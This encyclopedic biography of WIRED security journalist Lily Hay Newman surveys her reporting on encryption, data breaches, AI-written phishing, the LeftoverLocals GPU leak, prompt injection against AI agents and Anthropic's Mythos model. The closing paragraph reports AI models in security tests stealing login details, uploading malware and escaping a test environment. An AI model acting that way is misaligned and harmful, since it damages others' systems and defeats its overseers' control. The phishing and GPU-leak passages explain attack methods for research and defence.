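# Lily Hay Newman: technology journalist and security writer at WIRED

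## Who is Lily Hay Newman, and how did she come to write about security?

Lily Hay Newman is a technology journalist and a senior writer at WIRED, an American magazine about technology and its effects on society. She covers information security, digital privacy and hacking. She trained as a science writer at New York University. Before WIRED she worked at the online magazine Slate, where she wrote about security as well as robots, net neutrality and the end of clip art.

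Information security is the protection of computers, networks and data from theft, damage and misuse. Many security stories start from a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. If a friendly researcher finds the flaw first, the maker has a chance to fix it before anyone exploits it. Some attacks, such as phishing, don't need a software flaw. In phishing, the attacker sends deceptive messages meant to make people give up information or click a harmful link. Spearphishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person.

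End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The sender's device scrambles the text, and only the recipient's device holds the key that unscrambles it. The company carrying the message therefore has nothing readable to give the police, even under a court order, which is why governments keep returning to the subject. Some officials have wanted companies to build in "backdoors", deliberate ways around a product's protection. Security specialists mostly object that criminals or foreign spies could use them too.

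Readers of her later work also need to know what a large language model is. It is an AI system trained on a large amount of text that produces text in response to a request. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

### Science writing first

Newman double-majored in writing and the history of science and technology at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where she was also editor-in-chief of the student newspaper. She then interned at the newspaper Metro New York and the technology site Gizmodo. These details come from her short student biography in *SHERP 44 (2025-26)*, a page from NYU's Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program (SHERP) that also covers many earlier classes. In the biography's joking account, she "pretended she wanted to be a science writer" to make her college applications more convincing, then became interested for real. It lists her fascinations as supernovae,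 battery technology and colony collapse disorder, in which the worker bees vanish from a hive, but does not include computer security.

NYU lists her as "Lily Newman" in the programme's 31st class (2012–13). Scienceline, the online magazine that the programme's students run, lists her under her full name among the fifteen past contributors from that class.

The programme trains people to report on technical subjects for readers who have no training in them. NYU's *Science, Health & Environmental Reporting* describes the current course as eleven classes over sixteen months, leading to a Master of Arts in Journalism. Students write and rewrite stories for Scienceline or outside publications, learn audio, video, programming and data-mining, and do at least one internship. The 2012 curriculum may have differed in its details, but such training would be useful on the security beat, where a story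 often begins with a technical paper or conference talk that few readers could follow unaided.

### Slate and Future Tense

At Slate, Newman was a technology reporter and the staff writer for Future Tense, which was both a section of the magazine and a programme of public events. Slate's *Oh No, This Is Exactly How Last Winter Started* (2014), a page of Future Tense posts, describes the project as a partnership of Slate, the New America Foundation and Arizona State University. The foundation, now called New America, is a think tank in Washington. The university took part through its Center for Science and the Imagination, and its *Future Tense* site republishes articles from Slate.

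The events give an idea of the people around her. The partners announced a day-long event in Washington for 2 October 2014 on science fiction and invention, built around an essay by the novelist Neal Stephenson. The programme included a session on the internet, surveillance and privacy. One of the session's speakers was Barton Gellman, who was covering for the Washington Post the documents leaked little more than a year earlier by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). A publication about technology and society could hardly have avoided surveillance in 2014, whatever its staff writer's own interests.

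Three archived index pages, covering parts of the period from 30 October to 5 December 2014, list 36 posts under her name from fourteen working days. That is about two and a half posts a day, which left little time for long investigations. Judging by the headlines, five posts are about security, five are about privacy, and the other 26 are about other consumer technology and its oddities.

Slate's *Future Tense* (2014), the earliest of the three pages, has several of the security and privacy items close together. On 31 October she wrote that police in Virginia could make people unlock their devices with a fingerprint. On 4 November she covered a rise in government requests to Facebook for user data, and on 5 November a former NSA lawyer's view that encryption had been bad business for the phone maker BlackBerry. In the same week she wrote about astronauts playing with blobs of water, new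 skin colours for emoji, and unidentified drones over French nuclear plants. She also covered Amazon's new loudspeaker, described in her headline as an "Always-On Personal Assistant", and a forthcoming film about a sentient robot.

Newman wrote less about security the following week. Slate (2014) listed eleven of her posts from 10 to 12 November, and the only one clearly about privacy covered Firefox's new "Forget" button and anonymous search. Two posts were about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Others covered a casino that had sent promotional emails to compulsive gamblers because of a software glitch, and a German company that offered people free heat if they would house its servers.

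Newman published three security stories within four days in the first week of December (Slate, 2014). "Uber's Database Could Be Tempting for Hackers", from 2 December, turns a privacy worry about how much a taxi app knows about its passengers into a security worry about what happens if somebody steals the records.

Two days later, she published "Maybe North Korea Didn't Hack Sony Pictures". Attackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace had broken into the film studio, taken a vast quantity of data and wrecked its internal systems. Many people blamed North Korea because the studio had made *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of the country's leader. Her article appeared fifteen days before the FBI formally accused North Korea on 19 December. That day, the Los Angeles Times' *The Sony hack* (2014) still described much of the evidence as circumstantial and noted that hackers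 and security specialists were far from unanimous.

In January the FBI's director, James Comey, made a firmer case, saying that some of the attackers' emails had come from internet addresses that only North Korea used. A columnist in Slate (2015) was still unpersuaded because the public had only Comey's word for it. The doubters' case weakened in 2018, when the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer over the attack, but "maybe" was a fair reading of what anybody outside the government knew on 4 December 2014. The episode is also a good introduction to attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. Intruders can route their traffic through other people's machines and leave false clues, and the agencies with the best evidence often keep it secret, so reporters have to decide how far to trust an official's assurance.

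Her third security story that week, on 5 December, covered the Secure Data Act, a bill that would have barred the government from requiring backdoors or other vulnerabilities in American software and electronics, including smartphones. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, had introduced it after officials proposed making companies weaken the security of their own products. His office argued in *Wyden Introduces Bill To Ban Government-Mandated Backdoors Into Americans’ Cellphones and Computers* that such mandates would harm national security as well as privacy.

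Most of this work approached security through law, policy and company behaviour. None of the ten headlines is about a newly discovered technical flaw. Future Tense ran more technical pieces in those weeks, but they were by other writers. Andy Greenberg, a security reporter at WIRED, wrote about an unpatchable flaw in USB devices, and Josephine Wolff wrote about research into why people struggle to notice a hijacked email account. So in late 2014 Newman was still a general technology reporter rather than a security specialist, though she often wrote about encryption, personal data and the reach of the police.

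### The move to WIRED

She had made the change by 9 March 2019, when she appeared at South by Southwest (SXSW), the technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. Her speaker's page there, SXSW's *Lily Hay Newman*, lists her as a WIRED staff writer "focused on information security, digital privacy, and hacking". The last of the Slate posts described above appeared more than four years earlier, and her biographies give neither the date of the move nor her reason for specialising. The Slate headlines make the choice unsurprising, but it is unclear whether she sought a security job or WIRED happened to have one open. She has since become a senior writer.

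The same page lists her work in Gizmodo, Popular Mechanics, the business magazine Fast Company, and IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional association of electrical engineers. SXSW notes that participants supply these descriptions, so this is in effect her own account of her career. InfoconDB, a database of security conferences and their speakers, has an entry titled *Lily Hay Newman* with nearly the same text, which probably comes from the same source. Neither biography mentions an award.

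Booz Allen Hamilton presented the SXSW session, which ran for an hour from 12:30 p.m. The consulting firm does much of its business with the US government, including defence and intelligence agencies. The festival's page for Newman doesn't give the session's title or subject.

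## What has she reported on hacking, surveillance and privacy?

Newman was already covering security for WIRED a year before she appeared at SXSW. In February 2018 she reported that American border officers could not tell whether the data on a passport's chip was genuine. Her starting point was a letter from two senators, including Ron Wyden, whose bill against backdoors she had covered at Slate. In several later stories she also returned to subjects from her months there, especially encryption.

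### Passports that nobody checked

An electronic passport has a chip that repeats the details on the printed page, including the photograph. The chip also stores a digital signature, which ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, explains in its guidance for border authorities. Each country signs the data with a private key, which it keeps secret, and hands out a linked public key, which lets a border computer check a signature but not make one. If a forger changes a single character on the chip, the check fails. Each country also has a master pair of keys, which it uses to vouch for the key that signs passports. The border computer has to trace the signature back to the master key, so the border agency first needs authentic copies of other countries' certificates.

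A successful check proves that the issuing country wrote the data and that nobody has changed it since. A faithful copy of the chip also passes, because it has the same valid signature. ICAO describes separate, optional tests for detecting clones. Somebody also has to compare the chip's data with the printed page, and the photograph with the traveller.

The United States began putting chips in its passports in 2006, and from 2007 it required countries whose citizens can visit without a visa to do the same. But it didn't install the software to check the chips' digital signatures. In *Border Security* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended building the check, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed. By July 2011 its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), had studied the problem but put its resources elsewhere.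 In January 2014 CBP officials told GAO they would not build the system. They doubted it would add enough to the biometric and biographic checks on foreign visitors to justify the cost.

Senator Ron Wyden's office published his letter with Senator Claire McCaskill on 22 February 2018, eight years after the audit. The campaign group Privacy International summarises Newman's story in *US border patrol hasn't validated e-passport data for years*. A forger would have needed the skill to alter the chip and then change the paper document to match, but people commonly trust what they see on a screen. Fixing the gap in validation would probably cost a few million dollars.

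CBP switched the check on in June 2022, nearly 16 years after the first American passports with chips. It later told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it had validated more than three million passports and the system had contributed to 12 arrests. The check worked for passports from every country in the visa waiver programme except Andorra.

Twelve arrests in three million checks is one in 250,000. A sceptic could take that as support for the officials who doubted the benefit in 2014. But the figure leaves out any forgers who stayed away, and a check this cheap doesn't have to catch many people to be worthwhile.

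Wyden liked the system partly because it worked without "massive databases of private data". CBP has since come to rely more on travellers' faces. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a rule in force since 26 December 2025 provides for collecting facial images from noncitizens as they enter and leave the country. A CBP official called biometrics a "bedrock" of identification in Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a 'bedrock' of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026), but said the agency could not yet photograph or fingerprint people in the vehicle lanes at land borders without shutting down commerce. CBP has also let migrants into the country with fake papers, according to an inspector general's finding that Biometric Update reported in September 2025. The agency accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, including yearly training in spotting forgeries.

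### Encryption and the search for abuse images

Newman lists a number for Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, on her Mastodon profile, an ordinary precaution for a reporter with confidential sources. The same encryption makes it harder to find child sexual abuse material. A company that can read its users' files can compare them with known abuse images and report any matches. With end-to-end encryption, the company's servers hold only scrambled data, so the comparison finds nothing.

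Riana Pfefferkorn, a defender of encryption who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, accepts that abuse images are the hard case. In *EU Member States Still Cannot Agree About End-to-End Encryption*, Pfefferkorn (2023) wrote that companies have effective ways to detect most other kinds of illegal content without scanning.

There are two ways to scan pictures despite end-to-end encryption. The company can keep a key for itself, but then the encryption is no longer end-to-end. Or the phone can examine a picture before encrypting it, which engineers call client-side scanning. This leaves the encryption intact, but the phone searches its owner's pictures on someone else's behalf, and whoever writes the list of forbidden images decides what it looks for.

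In August 2022, Newman reported that Meta was expanding its tests of end-to-end encryption in Facebook Messenger. Until then, most people had to turn it on for each conversation. Meta began making it the default for personal chats in December 2023, so it could no longer scan their contents on its servers.

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan for client-side scanning. An iPhone would compute a digital fingerprint of each photo being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compare it with fingerprints of known abuse images. EFF, an American digital rights group, gathered 25,000 supporters against the plan and flew a plane over Apple's headquarters. Apple put the plan on hold within a month.

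In December 2022, Newman reported that Apple had permanently dropped its plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos. The company announced several new iCloud security features the same day. In a statement to WIRED, which Gizmodo Australia also printed, Apple argued that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". It said it would instead work on Communication Safety, a feature that warns children about nude pictures in their messages. CNN attributed the decision to the backlash in a report carried by KSL NewsRadio, *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022).

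Apple did not explain its reasons in any detail until the following August, when a child safety group called the Heat Initiative pressed it to detect abuse images in iCloud. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) describes the reply from Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety. He wrote that scanning would create "new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit", a line that IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) quotes from WIRED's report. He said it could also lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of other encrypted messaging systems. Apple was now making much the same argument that EFF had used against it. Without scanning, an account can hold abuse images that the police already know about and nobody will notice, which the Heat Initiative was unwilling to accept.

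Apple could make this choice because scanning was voluntary, but European Union officials wanted to make it compulsory. A draft regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have required online services to search private messages for abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult tries to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. In May 2023 Newman and two WIRED colleagues, Morgan Meaker and Matt Burgess, obtained a leaked survey of 20 member states' views on how the law should treat encryption. Most favoured some form of scanning.

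Spain went furthest, with its representatives calling it desirable to "legislatively prevent EU-based service providers from implementing end-to-end encryption" and suggesting that a server along the way should decrypt messages automatically. Officials in democracies usually praise encryption before proposing a way around it, and Pfefferkorn noted that such an open request for a ban was very rare by 2023. Spain's request is the best evidence that the leak was valuable.

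Pixel Envy concluded that nearly all of these governments, except those of Estonia, Finland and Germany, wanted to weaken privacy and security. Pfefferkorn was more cautious because the answers came from a working party on law enforcement. Police forces reliably argue for what the police need, so a country's final position might well be softer. She also placed 11 countries between the six most hostile to encryption and the three friendliest. Denmark, for instance, didn't want to ban end-to-end encryption, but its police often found abuse material on encrypted services, and it thought that exempting those services would defeat the purpose of the law. Belgium and Poland supported strong encryption but also asked for a way to lift it on a court's order or, in Poland's case, a parent's, which a company offering end-to-end encryption can't provide.

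Romania shared the security specialists' objection to backdoors but worried that encrypted services would become a "safe haven" for criminals, and it sided with "protecting children". Pfefferkorn replied that encryption protects 447 million Europeans, including children, and that the vast majority are not criminals. Lithuania considered mistrust of the police unwarranted because strict rules govern their work. In response, Pfefferkorn cited the Catalan politicians whose phones Spain had infected with spyware.

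In an analysis that also leaked, the legal service of the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, had concluded that the draft was probably unlawful. EU law forbids imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor their users, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights limits how far a state can intrude on people who are not under suspicion.

The member states did not agree on a position until November 2025, and by then they had dropped compulsory scanning and proposed to let companies keep scanning voluntarily. Critics were still uneasy. *The 'Free' World Is Coming for Your Private Messages* (2025), in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, treated the European debate as a sign that "even nominally free countries are becoming intrusive".

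Individual governments had meanwhile sought backdoors of their own. Early in 2025, Britain ordered Apple to provide a way around iCloud's strongest encryption option, which Apple had announced the day it gave up scanning. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *More Countries are Demanding Backdoors to Encrypted Apps* (2025) that Sweden and France were also considering backdoors. French legislators rejected their country's proposal that spring.

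### Stolen data and online crime

On 6 October 2023 Newman reported on the theft of customer data from 23andMe, a company that tests people's DNA for clues to their ancestry and health. A sample of the data had appeared on a criminal forum. The thieves had tried usernames and passwords stolen earlier from other companies, a method called credential stuffing that works when people reuse their passwords. They got into about 14,000 accounts this way. Many customers had chosen to share details with their genetic relatives through the site, so each account also gave access to many other people's profiles. In December the company confirmed that the thieves had taken information about 6.9 million people, nearly half of its customers.

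The headline on Newman's story described a targeted attack on Ashkenazi Jews. The sellers had advertised one batch of data as a list of Ashkenazi Jews and another as a list of people of Chinese descent. The theft turned out to reach far beyond either group, so the headline describes what was on sale that week better than it describes the whole breach. But it did identify the particular danger in the data, which exposed customers' ancestry, something they couldn't change as they could a password.

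23andMe made two-step login compulsory, and was criticized for blaming customers who had not changed their passwords. In 2025, British and Canadian regulators found that the company's own protections had been inadequate and that it had ignored warning signs. Britain fined 23andMe £2.31 million. The company had already filed for bankruptcy, and a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought nearly all of it for $305 million. A judge has since approved a $46.75 million settlement over the breach.

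In July 2024, Newman covered a breach at AT&T, the American phone company, that a second login step would also have made harder. Intruders had copied the call and text records of roughly 110 million people, nearly all of AT&T's customers, from a cloud database protected only by a username and password. The database was on Snowflake, a service that stores data for other companies. Krebs on Security (2024), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported the details when AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July.

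The records covered six months and did not directly include names or addresses. But according to a letter to AT&T's chief executive that Senator Blumenthal's office published, anyone can easily find the name that goes with a phone number, and some of the records also revealed locations, so together they amount to a logbook of people's lives. Encrypting the content of calls would not have prevented this, because a phone company has to know which number is calling which.

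AT&T had delayed announcing the breach, citing national security and public safety. Later reporting makes that concern look reasonable. 404 Media's *Hackers Mined AT&T Breach for Data on Trump's Family, Kamala Harris* cites unnamed people who said the hackers searched the records for Harris, Melania and Ivanka Trump, and Marco Rubio's wife. AT&T reportedly paid a hacker about $370,000 to delete the data.

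In 2026, Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty to computer fraud and to a conspiracy to hack and extort more than 165 organisations that used Snowflake. He also admitted stealing the AT&T records, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in August. In a Justice Department statement, an FBI official put the amount extorted in the millions of dollars. On 25 September, a court sentenced an American soldier to 70 months in prison for his part in hacking phone companies and stealing AT&T customers' records. Krebs on Security reports that he must also pay nearly $300,000 in restitution. ShinyHunters, a criminal group that Newman had written about in 2020, allegedly made some of the ransom demands to Snowflake's customers.

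In October 2024 Newman reported on the spread of forced-labour scam operations beyond Southeast Asia. Scammers strike up a friendship or romance with a stranger by text message, keep it going for weeks or months, and then steer the victim into a fake investment, without needing to hack anything. Gangs run many of these operations from guarded compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where they hold workers lured by false job offers and force them to write the messages. As the operations spread, a raid in one country does less to stop them, because the gangs can carry on elsewhere. Police who trace a message may also find that its sender is a victim of the gang.

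## How did AI security become part of her reporting?

AI security covers attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, and the defences against both. Scam gangs hold workers captive to write their messages, but a large language model can write them for pennies, so phishing was one of the first areas where AI and information security met. Newman was reporting on AI security by January 2024, when she and Matt Burgess covered a flaw in graphics chips that could expose a chatbot's answers. In April 2026 she covered an AI model that its maker considered too good at hacking to release.

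### Phishing emails from a language model

Researchers were testing AI phishing more than a year before ChatGPT's release. On 6 August 2021, four security specialists from Singapore's Government Technology Agency presented an experiment at Black Hat USA, a large security conference. *Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021) described a phishing campaign carried out mostly with commercial AI services. The campaign was a "red team" exercise, in which specialists attack an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

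The team first gave a target's LinkedIn profile, tweets and blog posts to Humantic AI, a service that analyses personalities for salespeople and recruiters. It returned advice on how to approach the person, such as being formal and objective. The team turned the advice into plain instructions for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, which wrote an email that someone then had to edit. One draft was a request for an employee to fill in a privacy form. It cited Singapore's data protection law, included a realistic but invented link and set a deadline in September 2018.

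The three exercises had 25, 117 and 10 targets for each method, AI and manual. People who fell for a first, general email could then receive a more personal one designed to get their login details. The team concluded that the AI method had done better than the manual one, "despite testing limitations".

Those limitations are large. In a group of 25, one person's click moves the result by four percentage points, so a lead of eight clicks to four would look like a doubling but could easily be luck. The human-written emails did so badly in the first stage that the team never followed them with personal ones, so the second stage of the AI test, which had only 17 people, had nothing to be compared with. People also edited the AI's drafts, so the experiment compared people using AI with people working alone. However, browsers flagged the AI campaign's web address as suspicious, which may have lowered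 its success rate.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) gives a clearer comparison. Ordinary scam emails from online databases got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and emails that AI produced without human help each got 54%. Adding a person to the AI process raised the figure only to 56%. Much of the gap between 12% and 54% probably comes from personal detail, since the ordinary scams weren't tailored to their recipients. The equal scores for AI and human experts matter more, because a human expert has to spend time on each victim. An attacker therefore gains a great deal from AI even if it is no more persuasive.

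The evidence on text messages is less clear. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) describes a small pilot in which GPT-4 and people wrote messages for the same targets. It didn't establish that the AI's messages were more convincing, or that the two kinds were equally convincing. It also relied on people saying whether they would click, rather than observing whether they did. The topic had a clearer effect, with job-related messages tempting people more than the others. Research on AI phishing had grown enough for a review, *SoK* (2025), whose sources include studies of voice calls, emails in several languages and emails aimed at healthcare workers.

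The Singapore team also looked for a way to detect AI-written text. People tend to use unlikely words more often than language models do. In the team's samples, human writers used words outside GPT-3's top 100 guesses 7.23 times as often as GPT-3 did. The ratio was 2.88 for a version of GPT-2, an older model, that had extra training on particular texts. Lim and colleagues called such detectors brittle because their success depends on which model wrote the text.

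The 2024 email study tested language models as filters instead. The models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what it was for. But only 18 of the 381 emails in the larger test were legitimate, too few to show how often such a filter would hide legitimate email.

### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024, Newman and Burgess reported a flaw in graphics chips that an attacker could exploit without tricking anyone. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that one user of a computer could read another user's chatbot answers from memory that the graphics chip had not cleared. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf worked at Trail of Bits, a security company in New York.

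A graphics chip, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw images, but it now does most of the arithmetic in AI systems. Its processors are arranged in groups, and each group shares a small amount of very fast "local memory", where a program keeps numbers it needs repeatedly. Programs take turns using the chip. On the flawed chips, a program's numbers stayed in local memory after it finished, and the next program could read them.

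The researchers tested for this with two short programs. The "writer" filled local memory with a known number, such as 123, and the "listener" copied whatever was there. If the copy contained that number, the chip was leaking data. An attack program can be less than ten lines long and usually needs no special privileges.

An eavesdropper who recovers leftover numbers still has to turn them into a readable answer. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights, which are fixed numbers learned in training. The last layer multiplies a short list of numbers, *x*, by a large table of weights, *W*. The result, *Wx*, determines the next token, so an eavesdropper who has both *W* and *x* can work out what the model is about to write.

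In the researchers' demonstration, *W* took up 128 MB, too much to steal, but the victim was using an open model, so the attacker only had to identify it and download a copy. About 80 MB of weight fragments, collected during one pass through the model's 33 layers, were enough to recognise it. The list *x* took up only 4 KB and fitted entirely into local memory. The attacker found it by looking for a 4 KB block of numbers with zeros on either side, then multiplied it by *W* to get the next token.

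The AMD card in the demonstration leaked about 5.5 MB each time a program ran on it, which added up to 181 MB for each query to the model. The stolen text had some repeated, missing and wrong words, but it was easily good enough to follow the conversation.

The researchers made the attack somewhat easier by replacing one multiplication routine in the victim's software, llama.cpp, with a more standard version, although they believed a more complicated attack would work on the original. An attacker also had to run a program on the same machine at the same time. On phones, this program could not run in the background, so it had to be on screen beside the victim's app or swap places with it quickly. Websites could not use the flaw, because browsers clear the memory first.

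Large cloud companies rarely let customers share a graphics chip, but the researchers saw leaks on Linux servers with several users, even between Docker containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. The most likely victim was therefore someone running an open model on a shared server. A customer of a big commercial chatbot was much safer because the attacker could not download the model's weights.

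The researchers tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google then found it in some chips from a fourth company, Imagination. Nvidia and Arm confirmed that their chips did not have the flaw, and the researchers saw no sign of it in Intel's. Repairs were uneven on 1 February 2024:

| Maker | Where the leak appeared | Repairs by 1 February 2024 |
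|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, third-generation iPad Air, MacBook Air with M2 chip | Fixes in the newer A17 and M3 chips; the iPad appeared to have one too, but the MacBook still leaked |
| AMD | Two Radeon cards and a Ryzen processor | None yet |
| Qualcomm | Two phones with Snapdragon chips | A fix for some devices |
| Imagination | Devices that Google tested | A fix, released in December 2023 |

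Memory has to be cleared before another program can read it. One driver for AMD chips already wiped local memory after each program, but it did so as a separate job, so a listener could run between the program and the wipe. AMD rates the flaw's severity as medium in its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks* and offers a new operating mode for supported products. The mode prevents programs from running on the chip at the same time and clears the chip's registers, another small store of data, between programs.

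Researchers had earlier found similar memory leaks in Nvidia's chips, which may be why Nvidia had dealt with the problem. AI made the leftover data more valuable, because people type things into a chatbot that they would never put in a video game. Sorensen notes in an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, which helped warn the makers, that most neural-network calculations use local memory heavily, so the flaw could affect many other AI systems. Sorensen and Khlaaf also objected to the idea that open models are safe simply because outsiders can inspect them. Here openness helped the attacker, and the models ran on chips whose workings outsiders could not inspect.

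### AI agents

AI agents act through software and online accounts as well as answering questions, so their mistakes can do more than produce a bad answer. OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a calendar, reply to messages and control a browser, quickly became popular. Within weeks, security researchers had found more than 40,000 exposed copies leaking passwords, access keys and months of private conversations. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Newman covered IronCurtain, security researcher Niels Provos's project to build a safer AI assistant.

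### The argument over Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their software first. Newman's story that day had the headline "Anthropic Teams Up With Its Rivals to Keep AI From Hacking Everything". The headline is poor evidence of her own view of the risk, because editors commonly write headlines and this one describes what the companies hoped to prevent. Two weeks later she reported that Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser.

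Anthropic had already accidentally revealed the model's existence by misconfiguring its publishing system. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the leak and discusses whether the coalition could repair the internet before other AI developers caught up.

The first argument that Mythos was a new danger is that, according to Anthropic, it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers are known for checking their code carefully, so neglect probably doesn't explain why it was missed. Mythos was also far better than Anthropic's previous best model at turning flaws into attacks. In tests based on Firefox, it produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier model produced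 two.

A commentator in Fortune (2026) was more worried about chaining, in which an attacker combines several flaws. One flaw might let an attacker run code inside a browser, a second might let that code escape the browser, and a third might give it control of the computer. Defenders often assume a weakness in one layer is harmless as long as the next layer holds. A model that can build the whole chain by itself makes that assumption much riskier.

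Other people thought the panic was misplaced. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI* compares AI to better lock cutters for bicycle thieves, who will steal only slightly more because so many bicycles already have poor locks or none. Newman's earlier stories give this argument some support, since the hackers who stole data from 23andMe and AT&T got in through weak logins rather than by discovering new software flaws.

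In *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, Nolan (2026) raised the possibility that the real risks already existed. The security company Aisle soon reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. However, Aisle knew from the announcement which flaws to look for, which is considerably easier than searching millions of lines of code for a flaw that might not exist.

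In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie accepted that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly, but complained that it had published only "a highlight reel" and had not said how often Mythos reported flaws in sound code. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent ones in patched code. If Mythos did this often, attackers and defenders would still need experts to sort through its reports.

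Schneier and Lie also expected Mythos to perform worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software, because its training included less of that kind of code. But an attacker who knows those systems could supply the knowledge the model lacks. They therefore wanted independent audits and access for specialists outside the 50 organisations. They didn't think one private company should decide which hospitals and power grids get protection first. But wider access also makes a model harder for its maker to control, and a few unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

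Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. The Firefox tests used an imitation of the browser with some protections missing, and Anthropic acknowledged that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Without those bugs, Mythos gained full control in fewer than 5% of attempts. Mozilla's 271 fixes are better evidence because they were made to the real browser. In May, employees of the security company Calif.io used Mythos to build an attack on Apple's M5 chips.

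Finding flaws then turned out to be much quicker than repairing them. In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had reported in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* an industry veteran's warning that repair was the real problem. By September, according to security researcher Patrick Garrity, software makers had heard about only 10% of the flaws Mythos had found and had fixed fewer than 1%. Mozilla was unusually fast. AI may also be adding to the backlog. A writer at Lawfare points out that AI coding assistants learn from public code, including its bad habits, and may add malicious software packages that look useful.

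The people who blamed old neglect were right about what most needed fixing, but that isn't a good reason to worry less about Mythos. A flaw that nobody has found does little harm, however careless the programmer was. Once a model can find it cheaply, each month it goes unrepaired gives attackers another month to find it too. Anthropic's restriction provided only a little extra time to make repairs. In June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that hand cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

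That summer's accidents also involved both carelessness and new capability. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real systems during routine security tests, because a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left them connected to the internet. The models stole login details and uploaded malware to legitimate code repositories. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) treats this as an avoidable human mistake. It is harder to explain that way how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment the same month, because it used a previously unknown vulnerability. By October the programmer Simon Willison had written 20 posts about such accidents. One of them (Willison, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website.
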